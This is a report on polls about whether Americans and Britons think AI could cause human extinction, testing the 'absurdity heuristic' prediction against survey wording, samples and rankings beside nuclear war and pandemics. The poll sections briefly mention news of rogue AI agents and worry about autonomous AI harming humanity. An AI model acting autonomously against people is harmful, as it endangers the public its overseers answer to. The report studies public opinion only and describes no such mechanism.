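# Polls on AI-caused human extinction and the prediction that people would dismiss it as absurd

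## The absurdity heuristic and what it predicts

The absurdity heuristic is the shortcut of judging a claim improbable because it is unlike anything familiar. Since the mid-2000s, writers on catastrophic risk have argued that this shortcut makes people dismiss disasters that have never happened, especially human extinction. Yet in many polls, large shares of the public say that artificial intelligence could end humanity, or that they worry it will. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national US poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI.

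Whether such poll answers refute the theory depends on what the theory claims. Nobody stated it as a forecast about polls, so the forecast has to be inferred from a handful of essays, most of them by one man.

### Strangeness as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described the absurdity heuristic in a short blog essay, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). He started from the representativeness heuristic, already known to psychologists, by which people judge how likely something is by how well it fits a type. He had recounted the standard demonstration in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 88 undergraduates about a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and 89% of them ranked "bank teller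 and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The absurdity heuristic is the mirror image. The less an event resembles the familiar kind, the less probable it seems. Yudkowsky's examples are an egg that unscrambles itself, water that flows upward, dead people who come back to life, and machines that think. (The list dates from 2007.)

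The absurdity heuristic usually works, because most things that look impossible are. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* that nobody can do without it. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether he was making the error he warned others about. Alexander replied that even a careful estimate of the building's cost would rest on premises he had not argued for. For instance, he would assume that the Saudis have no secret construction technology, because the idea that they do seems absurd. Anyone who questions every premise never finishes, so relying on the heuristic is not a mistake in itself, but it leads to error, called absurdity bias, when people apply it where familiarity is a poor guide to truth.

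Yudkowsky names three circumstances in which the absurdity heuristic becomes a bias. The first is when people know a law that answers the question. Someone who knows why objects fall can calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise, and the calculation should outweigh the oddity of a thing falling upward, but people find it hard to trust until they see the balloon go up. His historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was charged with fraud in 1913 for telling investors that the human voice would soon be transmitted across the Atlantic. The second is when people have abstract evidence that falls short of a law. If studies show that extra spending on medicine has no net effect (Yudkowsky assumes they do), people who reject the finding simply because medicine cures show the bias. The third is when the surface features of a subject change, and his main example is the future.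 Ordinary life changes so much over fifty years that resemblance to the present is little help in forecasting. Deep laws still hold, and as far as he knows no event of the 20th century violated the conservation of energy, but people who cry "absurd!" are seldom appealing to a deep law.

Extinction caused by AI is mainly a case of the changing future. Hardly any poll respondents have a theory of machine intelligence that settles the question, so Yudkowsky would urge only the modest correction of saying "I don't know". A respondent who ticks "not sure" has therefore not dismissed the possibility.

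Yudkowsky also makes the stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic has done worse than maximum entropy, which means assigning equal probability to every possible outcome. One reader objected in the comments that he was looking only at absurd-sounding things that came true, and recalled a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half were right or nearly so. Another reader defended him with a scoring argument. Suppose "absurd" means a 1% chance, but one in ten claims called absurd comes true. A forecaster who calls ten such claims absurd gives the actual outcomes a joint probability of 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.009. A forecaster who said 10% each time would have given them 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, which is about four times as high.

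That shows overconfidence, but it doesn't show that ignorance would have done better. Saying "I don't know" to a yes-or-no question amounts to answering 50%, and a forecaster who did that on all ten questions would score 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If calling a claim absurd means giving it a 1% chance, doing so scores worse than answering 50% only if more than about 15% of absurd-sounding claims come true. The defensible version of Yudkowsky's claim is the milder one, that strangeness is some evidence against a proposition, but much less than people suppose when they call it absurd.

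### Memory, films and extinction

Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* reaches a similar conclusion from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who live on flood plains, for example, refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices, and they seem to worry only about losses as large as those from the worst flood they remember. They should infer from small hazards that large ones are possible, but instead they assume that hazards won't get any larger. Yudkowsky suggests that people may similarly tend to underestimate the risk of an extinction event because humanity has never experienced one.

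The next year, he wrote more bluntly in the essay *Availability* that people do not recall events that have never happened and so deem them to have "probability zero". He called this an absurdity bias too, although it comes from failing to recall an example rather than from comparing a claim with a familiar type and finding a mismatch.

An AI catastrophe may not seem absurd even though it has no precedent, because most people remember one from a film. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* movies almost as if they were documentaries, recalling the plot as something that happened once and might well happen again. He calls this the fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence. If he is right, fiction raises the perceived probability of a machine uprising, and his chapter gives a reason to expect that people will *not* dismiss this particular catastrophe. He does not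 draw that conclusion himself. When he lists reasons why people fail to act on extinction risks, he includes films in which somebody always saves the world.

The chapter also describes how people think about extinction once the subject has come up. The largest catastrophes in recorded history killed tens of millions, and Yudkowsky suspected that people switch to a different mode of thought when they consider anything larger. Someone who would be horrified at a proposal to turn Paris to glass will discuss the end of the species "with perfect calm", because they associate the phrase with myth, prophecy and novels rather than with the death of their own family. He called this an anecdotal observation and added that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed. If the observation is sound, polls on extinction are hard to interpret, because a respondent might readily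 agree that AI could end the world while thinking of it only as a story.

### Silliness and normalcy

A few years later, a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, widened the idea. It responded to newspaper headlines about killer robots, which had appeared after Cambridge academics announced plans to study threats to human survival. The post proposed a "silliness heuristic", by which people judge at once, from the surface of a message, whether it deserves thought, and drop it if it seems silly. It distinguished four kinds of silliness.

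- Epistemic silliness covers claims that look obviously false, offend common sense, start from a very low probability or lack credible experts.
- A claim is practically silly if believing it would change nothing for the listener.
- Social silliness attaches to ideas that would make the listener look foolish, or link him with people he would rather not resemble.
- Political silliness covers ideas that have few supporters, that violate sacred values or that might harm the community if people discussed them.

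The reaction also spreads by association, so a serious research project illustrated with a red-eyed robot seems silly too. A reader asked how this differed from the absurdity heuristic, and was told that absurdity mainly accounts for the epistemic cases, while silliness also covers practical, social and political reasons for refusing to listen. The difference matters for the polls because someone filling in an anonymous online form has nobody to look foolish in front of.

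Normalcy bias differs from the absurdity heuristic. It is the tendency to expect things to go on as usual and to underreact to warnings, even when the danger doesn't seem absurd. People don't generally find floods absurd, but in *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*, an interview study, citizens said they had never seen such a flood and had expected to be safe on the roof. Most of the managers said they could not conceive of extensive damage because there had been no severe flood in the past, and some departments stayed in their offices with a few sandbags for protection. Residents who saw the offices still occupied may well have concluded that the danger was not serious.

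The absurdity heuristic and normalcy bias are not perfectly distinct, since "could not conceive" sounds much like absurdity. But someone who finds an event absurd denies that it can happen at all, while someone with normalcy bias may accept that it can and still live as if it won't.

### Three predictions

Out of this material come three claims that a survey could test. They differ in how firmly the texts support them.

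The *dismissal prediction* is that most people will call an unprecedented catastrophe impossible or not worth considering. Its nearest source is the "probability zero" sentence in *Availability*. The Practical Ethics post applies the same idea to AI, expressing certainty that many people would group the risk from machine intelligence with the risk from demon summoning, as too unlikely to be worth a moment's thought. The word "most" is this report's reconstruction, because a test needs a threshold and none of these texts gives a figure.

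Under the *ranking prediction*, people will rate an unprecedented catastrophe below dangers that have partial precedents, such as nuclear war or pandemics. Yudkowsky never states it in this form, but it follows from his flood material if remembered disasters make larger ones of the same kind seem more plausible, as Hiroshima might for a nuclear war that kills everyone. If people instead treat remembered disasters as a strict upper limit, as he says they do with floods, the prediction is somewhat weaker, because nobody remembers an extinction by any cause. The Practical Ethics post comes closer to stating it, since its author expects most people to regard nuclear war and climate change as large, well-understood risks and machine intelligence as a joke. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) come closer still in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how to talk to the public about AI.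 They argue that AI takeover has no precedent in human experience and that accepting it "feels like a leap of faith to most people". In a footnote, they explain that campaigns against nuclear weapons fared better because two cities had burned and, in 1983, millions of people still remembered the bombing of the Second World War.

The *priority prediction* is that people who grant the danger will still not treat it as something to act on. This prediction has the weakest link with absurdity, and a low priority for AI would be weak evidence for the absurdity heuristic in particular, because many other theories lead to the same result. Practical silliness would produce the pattern, but normalcy bias would produce it at least as well, and Yudkowsky's chapter describes further causes unrelated to strangeness. One is scope neglect, the failure of concern to grow with the size of the harm. When researchers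 asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from oil ponds, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Another is the bystander effect. Of people sitting alone in a room as smoke seeped under the door, 75% reported it, but only 10% did so when two confederates of the experimenter sat beside them and ignored the smoke. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that around 60% of the public tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI, but find no mass mobilization on the subject. They attribute this to the fear of death, a poor feel for exponential growth and the remoteness of the danger from personal experience.

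### What the advocates expected

Some people did expect the public to dismiss AI extinction risk before the polls came in, as suggested by the reaction of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling the world's most pressing problems. In April 2023 YouGov asked American adults about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, the organisation's comment on the result, called the figure "surprisingly high" and suggested that its staff might now worry less about "sounding like 'sci fi'" than they had over the previous ten years.

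Other writers had the same worry. Alexander lists AI risk among his beliefs that many people have found self-evidently absurd. The Practical Ethics post gives advice on presenting such research without it seeming silly. One suggestion is to choose a title too bland for any newspaper to cover. The author thinks the best method is to lead listeners from one unsurprising proposition to the next, which "may take a lifetime or more".

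These people had expected dismissal and had shaped their public language around it. The dismissal they feared was a little different from what a pollster measures, because their audience was largely editors, officials and research funders. The Practical Ethics author thought important people were *more* prone to social and political silliness than everyone else. A YouGov poll in which members of the public say AI worries them does not show that a minister would have said so in a meeting.

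### The argument for refutation

With the prediction stated, the case against the theory takes four premises.

1. If people judge dangers by the absurdity heuristic, most of them will dismiss a catastrophe that has no precedent.
2. Human extinction caused by AI is a catastrophe of that kind.
3. People who dismiss it will reveal as much when a survey asks them, by answering that it is impossible or that it does not concern them at all.
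4. Few respondents answer in that way.

It follows that people do not generally judge this danger by the absurdity heuristic. The argument is valid, so a defender of the theory has to reject one of its premises, and each has a weakness.

Premise 1 is stronger than the cautious wording of Yudkowsky's chapter, in which people "may tend" to underestimate extinction. A defender could fall back on that wording, but it is safe largely because no poll could count against it. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction by AI, so nobody can measure whether the public's estimate is too low. Premise 2 assumes that the idea was still unfamiliar when pollsters began to ask about it, which the *Terminator* films put in some doubt.

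Most of the difficulty lies in premise 3. Yudkowsky suspected that people react more sharply to an absurd claim when something is at stake. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street seems merely odd, but a man who asks for your wallet and promises that a little blue man will repay you with a pot of gold provokes much angrier disbelief. A poll asks respondents to give up nothing, so on Yudkowsky's account dismissal should be milder on a questionnaire than in an argument about what to fund or forbid. People also often neglect rare disasters because they do not know of them or never consider them, according to the research review *High impact low probability events*, but a survey removes this kind of neglect by asking respondents about AI-caused human extinction.

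Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion applies only to the prediction that people would dismiss AI extinction as absurd. People could take the risk seriously and still rank it below nuclear war, or do nothing about it.

### Samples, weights and margins

Premise 4 depends on counts from surveys. Most surveys about AI and extinction are online polls that use an opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers from which the pollster draws and weights its sample. The alternative is a random sample, in which the pollster selects people by chance and every member of the population has a known probability of selection.

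Weighting corrects for a sample that does not look like the population. If men make up half the population but only 40% of the sample, the pollster counts each man's answers 1.25 times and each woman's 0.83 times. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which YouGov carried out in September 2026, is typical in weighting its 2,051 US adults by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster knows about. If people who join online panels are unusually interested in technology at every age and level of education, these weights will not correct for that.

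The margin of error is the distance within which chance alone would usually keep a poll's result of the true figure, by convention in 95 samples out of 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, it is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 2,051 people and a share near one half, the margin is 2.2 percentage points. CBS News reports a slightly larger margin of 2.5 points, as expected, because a weighted sample carries less information than a simple random sample of the same size. A change between two such polls has to exceed about 3.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Subgroup results are less precise. For 500 respondents, the formula gives a margin of 4.4 points.

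A larger sample reduces only the margin of sampling error. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults a single question about AI and the end of the human race, the calculated margin was 0.7 points. Errors from the question's wording, the answer options, or the kind of person who volunteers for a panel would have been just as large with 20,000 respondents as with 1,000.

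## How many people call AI-caused extinction possible, likely or worrying

Pollsters have asked Americans whether AI could end humanity, how likely that is, and how much it concerns them. Someone can consistently believe that it could happen, think it probably won't, and be very worried about it, but headline writers often treat the answers as interchangeable.

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, asking how great a risk there was that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these together and wrote that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". This restates answers about the size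 of a risk as answers about whether it is possible. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes that sentence under a headline about fear, and the title of Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) is stronger still, although respondents who chose "moderate" had not said they were afraid.

### What each question measures

The weakest of these claims is that AI-caused extinction is possible. Everyone who gives it any chance above zero should agree, if they take the claim literally, but people evidently don't take it literally. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of respondents believed that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Even allowing for those with no opinion, the other 39% were probably not all certain that it could not. Many of them probably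 took "could" to mean "there is a real chance that". The phrase "threaten civilization" also covers outcomes short of extinction, such as the collapse of governments.

Questions about likelihood ask people to judge a probability, but the answer labels are vague and there is often no deadline. Someone who believes that a danger has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity in any given year would put the chance at about 1% over ten years and about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) over a thousand. That person could honestly call extinction very unlikely or rather likely, depending on the period they had in mind. Poll answers do change with the period. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about the end of the human race from any cause, 18% called it at least somewhat likely within the next decade and 51% within the next millennium.

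"Concerned" has a different problem, because it can express a judgement of probability or a feeling about the outcome. Someone who regards extinction as the worst thing that could happen may be "very concerned" about a 1% chance of it. People can also think something likely and not worry, perhaps because they expect to be dead by then or because nobody could prevent it. In the same YouGov poll, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about one.

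Despite this ambiguity, a high concern figure counts against the dismissal prediction, because people who are sincerely concerned about AI ending the human race have not dismissed the idea as absurd. But the figure can't be converted into a probability. "Not concerned" is harder to interpret, since the respondent may find the idea ridiculous or may find it plausible but remote.

### YouGov's two polls of April 2023

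On 3 April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The remaining answers were 23%, 17% and 13%, which on YouGov's usual scale would be, in order, not very concerned, not at all concerned and not sure.

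The extinction question was the last of three. Respondents had already been asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, and whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development. They had just read in the pause question that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". The extinction question assumed that AI could end humanity. Someone who thought this was nonsense had no way to say so, and would presumably have chosen "not at all concerned", as would people who thought it possible but didn't care.

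After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran another poll between 7 and 11 April, this time of 1,000 adult citizens. Its researchers made five changes to avoid turning respondents against AI before they answered and to avoid forcing them to accept that AI could end humanity.

- They dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the pause question to a place after the extinction questions. If the talk of "profound risks" had inflated concern, the figure should now fall.
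- They began with the end of humanity from any cause, asking how likely it was within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years and how concerned people were about it. Respondents therefore met the subject of extinction before they met AI as a cause of it.
- They asked how likely AI was to end humanity before asking about concern, and they put the concern question only to people who had not answered "impossible". This gave sceptics a way to reject the premise.
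- They listed AI alongside eight other possible causes, drawn partly from an earlier poll in which people had named causes in their own words. A questionnaire that mentions only AI hints that AI is the thing to worry about, and a list weakens the hint.
- They interviewed adult citizens instead of all adults. The two populations overlap so heavily that this change probably made little difference.

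In the follow-up, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, so the total was 46% in both polls. YouGov reported that Conjointly, another pollster, asked the same question and got similar results. In the same follow-up, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, and 10% called it impossible. YouGov calculated the concern figures as shares of the whole sample, including the 10% who never saw the concern question. Among those who did see it, 46/90, or about 51%, were concerned.

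The agreement between the polls is good evidence that the context of the original question did not produce the 46%. It is weaker evidence about the effect of any one change, because YouGov made all the changes at once. Removing the alarming letter may have lowered concern, and several opening questions about the end of humanity may have raised it again. The follow-up's margin of error of about 3 points could also hide a small effect.

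YouGov found weak evidence that naming a cause raises concern about extinction. Before YouGov named any cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. That is 3 points fewer than were later concerned about AI in particular, and well below the 66% concerned about nuclear weapons. YouGov calls this a case of the conjunction fallacy, the error in the Linda experiment, since extinction by AI cannot be more probable than extinction by any cause at all. But the fallacy applies only to judgments of probability. If "concerned" reports a feeling, people can be more disturbed by a specific threat than by an abstract one without making an error. Even so, part of the concern about AI may come from the act of mentioning it.

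In the same follow-up, YouGov tested the wording of its question on the proposed pause. It randomly assigned respondents to a bare question, the original question with the technology leaders' fears, or a version that added the critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but with roughly 330 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 7 points. Support under the original wording had been 69% a few days earlier, and fell 8 points when the time, the sample and the preceding questions changed. The extinction figure stayed the same, which suggests that concern about extinction was steadier than support for a pause.

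YouGov's follow-up also allows a rough check on how much the opt-in panel could have inflated concern by including too many AI users. Of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If the panel had ten percentage points too many frequent users and ten too few non-users, the total would be 2.6 points too high. Even if nobody in the population used AI tools, 37% would be concerned, provided that non-users on the panel resemble those off it.

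### Readings from 2025 and 2026

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults from 23 to 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The article's headline refers to fear, but its text describes Americans as "calmly assenting". Android Central (2025) reported the poll as showing that most Americans thought AI *will* destroy humanity one day.

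The 53% figure overstates how many respondents thought AI more likely than not to destroy humanity. Android Central also reports that 61% of the same sample called it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". If everyone answered all the items, at least 24% thought this likely and were also among the 63% who thought AI likely to become too advanced for people to control. At least 14% thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would destroy humanity. These beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, since a system less intelligent than people could still do terrible damage if someone connected it to weapons. But the answers are much easier to reconcile if "somewhat likely" meant "I can imagine that happening", or if some respondents tended to agree with whatever the questionnaire proposed.

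Another poll that used the word "likely" produced a figure about half as large. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters, polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026, said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Registered voters differ from adults in general, and "go extinct" is more definite than "destroy humanity". Other polls give no sign that belief in the danger halved in seven months, so the population, wording and answer scale probably explain most of the gap.

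Some poll questions are also conditional. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". People who expect safeguards can agree with this and remain fairly optimistic. For example, someone who puts the chance of harm at 80% without safeguards and 0% with them, and the chance that safeguards will be missing at 25%, would put the overall chance of harm at 20%. The question was also about "significant harm", which falls well short of extinction.

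Politico's question about risk has no such condition, but its answers may not all measure the same thing. "Almost certain" is a statement of probability, while "moderate risk" might describe a small chance of something terrible. Taken at face value, the 17% of adults who answered "almost certain" expect AI to destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the same 17% for both Donald Trump's voters and Kamala Harris's voters. The two groups differed on the next answer, "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

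The highest figure comes from a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026, in which 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned, 11% were not concerned at all, and about 2% had no opinion. The wording is mild, since a threat need not be carried out, and "could" and "potentially" each weaken the claim further. YouGov's April 2023 question had asked about AI that *will cause* the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's release also followed several weeks of news about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figure whatever the wording.

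Many respondents were thinking of dangers other than an AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. People who call AI a threat to human survival may therefore be thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed disease as well as a machine uprising. The CBS News poll of the same month asked about the two dangers separately. It found that most Americans worried about models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using models to harm others. However, the poll asked only about harm, which could include injury to a single person.

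ABC News, the Washington Post and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 2,545 US adults from 9 to 13 October 2026. They used a panel that Ipsos recruits by probability sampling, so the results provide a check on those from opt-in panels. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC's report as carried by The Pulse of NH, says that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI. Extinction ranked last among the risks. Far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) or increasing economic inequality (54%). These differences suggest that people weren't just using the questions to express a dislike of AI, since they would then have rated every risk as high.

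### How far the wording moves the figure

The table groups these results by what respondents had to judge. All the polls are American. "Remainder" covers all answers not listed, including "not sure".

| Type of question | Poll | What respondents judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | Reuters/Ipsos, published 17 May 2023, in Reuters | Whether AI could threaten civilization | 61% believed it could; remainder 39% |
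| Likely | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023, 1,000 adult citizens | How likely AI is to end the human race | 44% at least somewhat likely; 10% impossible; remainder 46% |
| Likely, with a condition | Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | Significant harm to humanity from advanced AI without proper safeguards | About 50% very likely; remainder about 50% |
| Likely | Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely; remainder 47% |
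| Likely | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters, in Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely; remainder 73% |
| Size of risk | Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults, in The Express Tribune | Risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | 17% almost certain; 20% significant; 26% moderate; remainder 37% |
| Size of risk | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026, 2,545 adults, in The Pulse of NH | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high; remainder 67% |
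| Concern | YouGov, 3 April 2023, 20,810 adults | AI causing the end of the human race | 19% very; 27% somewhat; then 23%, 17% and 13% |
| Concern, after screening | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023, 1,000 adult citizens | The same | 18% very; 28% somewhat; remainder 54%, including the 10% who said "impossible" |
| Concern | Quinnipiac University, released 30 September 2026, adults | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 38% very; 35% somewhat; 14% not so; 11% not at all |

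Comparing polls across the whole table mixes the effect of wording with the effect of time, because the earliest and latest polls are three and a half years apart. The three polls on extinction risk or human survival from September and October 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of wording. Within about a month, an editor could truthfully have reported that 17% of Americans thought AI almost certain to destroy humanity, that 33% saw a high risk of extinction, that 63% saw at least a moderate risk, or that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Much of this 56-point range comes from a single Politico question, which gives 17%, 37% or 63% depending on how many of its answer categories are added together.

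Questions about concern can be compared more closely. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports new results from September 2026 for its own question, with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned. If moderates fall somewhere between, the total was below 61%, at least 12 points under Quinnipiac's figure from the same month. Differences between the samples may explain some of that gap, and the softer phrase "could potentially threaten" may well explain the rest.

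Asking about a broader danger can produce a lower figure. When YouGov asked in 2026 about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, 14% were very concerned and 26% somewhat concerned, for a rounded total of 41%. AI is a technology, as are nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so anyone concerned about AI ending humanity should be at least as concerned about a technology doing so. Yet the total is lower than the 46% YouGov had found for AI alone three years earlier. The general wording seems to bring the danger to mind less than naming AI does, as with questions about extinction from any cause.

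The share of people giving the strongest answers varies less between polls than the total share expressing concern or seeing a risk. In autumn 2026, 38% were very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll, 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty in Politico's, and 33% saw a high risk in the ABC poll. Being very concerned differs from seeing a high risk, and the agreement may be partly luck. But it holds across three pollsters, and the ABC poll's random sample is only a few points below the others. Roughly a third of American adults, when asked, take the danger very seriously. The headline majorities also include people who chose milder answers, and their number depends heavily on the question's wording and the answer scale.

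### How many say that it cannot happen

The prediction that people would dismiss AI-caused extinction as absurd is about how many respondents choose the lowest answers on a poll's scale. Newspapers rarely report that share, but several of the polls allow an estimate.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 11% were not concerned at all, or 25% including those who were "not so concerned." In YouGov's poll of 20,810 adults, the corresponding figures appear to be 17% and 40%. These figures probably overstate how many people dismiss the danger, because they include people who accept that it exists but aren't worried about it.

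In Politico's poll, at most 37% of respondents saw no risk. That figure covers everyone who did not see at least a moderate risk, so it also includes people who saw a low risk and people who had no opinion. The group with no opinion may be large, since 22% of the same sample did not know how to answer a question about pausing AI development, according to The Blaze.

YouGov's follow-up of April 2023 is the most direct test of the prediction, since it let respondents call AI-caused extinction "impossible". One in ten did. That figure probably undercounts the people who dismiss the idea, because a careful person who puts the chance at one in a billion might consider the idea silly but still avoid the word "impossible". Many such people may be among the 46% who called extinction neither impossible nor at least somewhat likely. If all of that 46% dismissed the idea, the total would reach 56%,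 a bare majority. But that total includes everyone who merely thought extinction unlikely and everyone who was not sure, and "I don't know" is the answer Yudkowsky recommends.

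## How AI ranks against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

Few Americans call AI-caused extinction impossible, but they may still rank it well below dangers they know better. The prediction that they would rank it low could therefore be right even if the prediction that they would dismiss it as absurd is wrong.

Testing the ranking prediction requires asking the same respondents about several causes of extinction. Pollsters have done this in four formats: rating each cause separately, choosing up to three causes from a list, choosing only one, and answering an open-ended question with no list. AI ranks below both nuclear war and pandemics in every format, so the prediction holds in its simplest form. The size of the gap is less clear, because AI's share ranges from 46% in one format to 4% in another.

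### The four formats

AI polls best when people rate each cause separately. In YouGov's follow-up poll of April 2023, 1,000 citizens rated nine causes, and AI came fifth by concern, at 46%. Nuclear weapons and world war tied for first at 66%, followed by a pandemic at 53% and climate change at 52%.

AI ranked lower on likelihood than on concern. YouGov's article is hard to follow on this point, but a radio station's write-up, 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023), lists the figures for all nine causes. AI is seventh with 44%, overtaken by asteroids. AI was also the only cause that more people worried about than thought likely, though the two-point gap could be chance. For asteroids the gap was large and went the other way, with 50% calling an impact at least somewhat likely and 37% concerned about it. Timing may explain this. YouGov set no deadline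 in the likelihood question, so respondents could have counted an asteroid strike half a million years from now, which nobody alive today has much reason to worry about.

YouGov has since repeated the concern question for AI. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The total is within a point of the 2023 figure. YouGov published no ratings of nuclear war or pandemics with this poll, so it doesn't show whether AI's rank has changed.

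On closed-list questions, where the pollster supplies the possible answers, fewer people choose AI when they may pick only a few. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 citizens chose up to three of eleven named causes as the most likely to bring about human extinction. AI came fifth again, with 16%, less than a third of nuclear war's share and barely ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. Six weeks later, in YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), AI fell to seventh place with 12%. That 4-point fall is about the largest that chance would usually produce between two weighted samples of this size. The second sample had also just answered ten questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world, which may have led some people to choose other causes.

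Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked 2,444 American adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. AI came last of the five specific causes listed, with 4%. Elsey and Moss work for Rethink Priorities, a think tank that often polls on AI. It recruited the respondents through Prolific, an opt-in panel, and adjusted the results to match the population.

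For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to list, in their own words, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They used a language model to sort the answers into categories and checked its work by hand. They estimate that 9% of British adults would mention AI or robots. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked a similar question earlier, about 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

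| Format | Poll | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | Asteroid | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings: at least somewhat concerned | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 66% | 52% | 53% | 37% | 46% |
| Separate ratings: at least somewhat likely | The same poll, in 98 Rock | 70% | 53% | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| Up to three from a list | YouGov, US, August 2025 | 55% | 34% | 26% | 22% | 16% |
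| Up to three from a list | YouGov, US, September 2025 | 51% | 35% | 26% | 25% | 12% |
| One from a list | Elsey and Moss, US, April 2023 | 42% | second place | 8% | third place | 4% |
| Open-ended, three causes | Elsey and Moss, Britain, July–August 2024 | 42% | 58% | 37% | 25% (all cosmic events) | 9% |

The British figure for nuclear war also covers other weapons of mass destruction. Including people who wrote only "war" or "world war" would raise it to 75%. All six rows predate the news about rogue AI agents in the summer of 2026, so AI may rank higher now.

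### Why AI's share shrinks

A hypothetical respondent might give nuclear war a 10% chance of ending humanity, climate change 5%, pandemics 4% and AI 3%. A 3% chance of extinction is frightening, so she says she is concerned when a pollster asks about AI alone. If she can choose up to three causes from a list, she names nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and she gives the same answers to an open-ended question with three spaces. If she can choose only one cause, she names nuclear war. In a poll of a thousand people with her views, 100% would express concern about AI in the first format and none would name it in the other three, even though their views were the same in all four.

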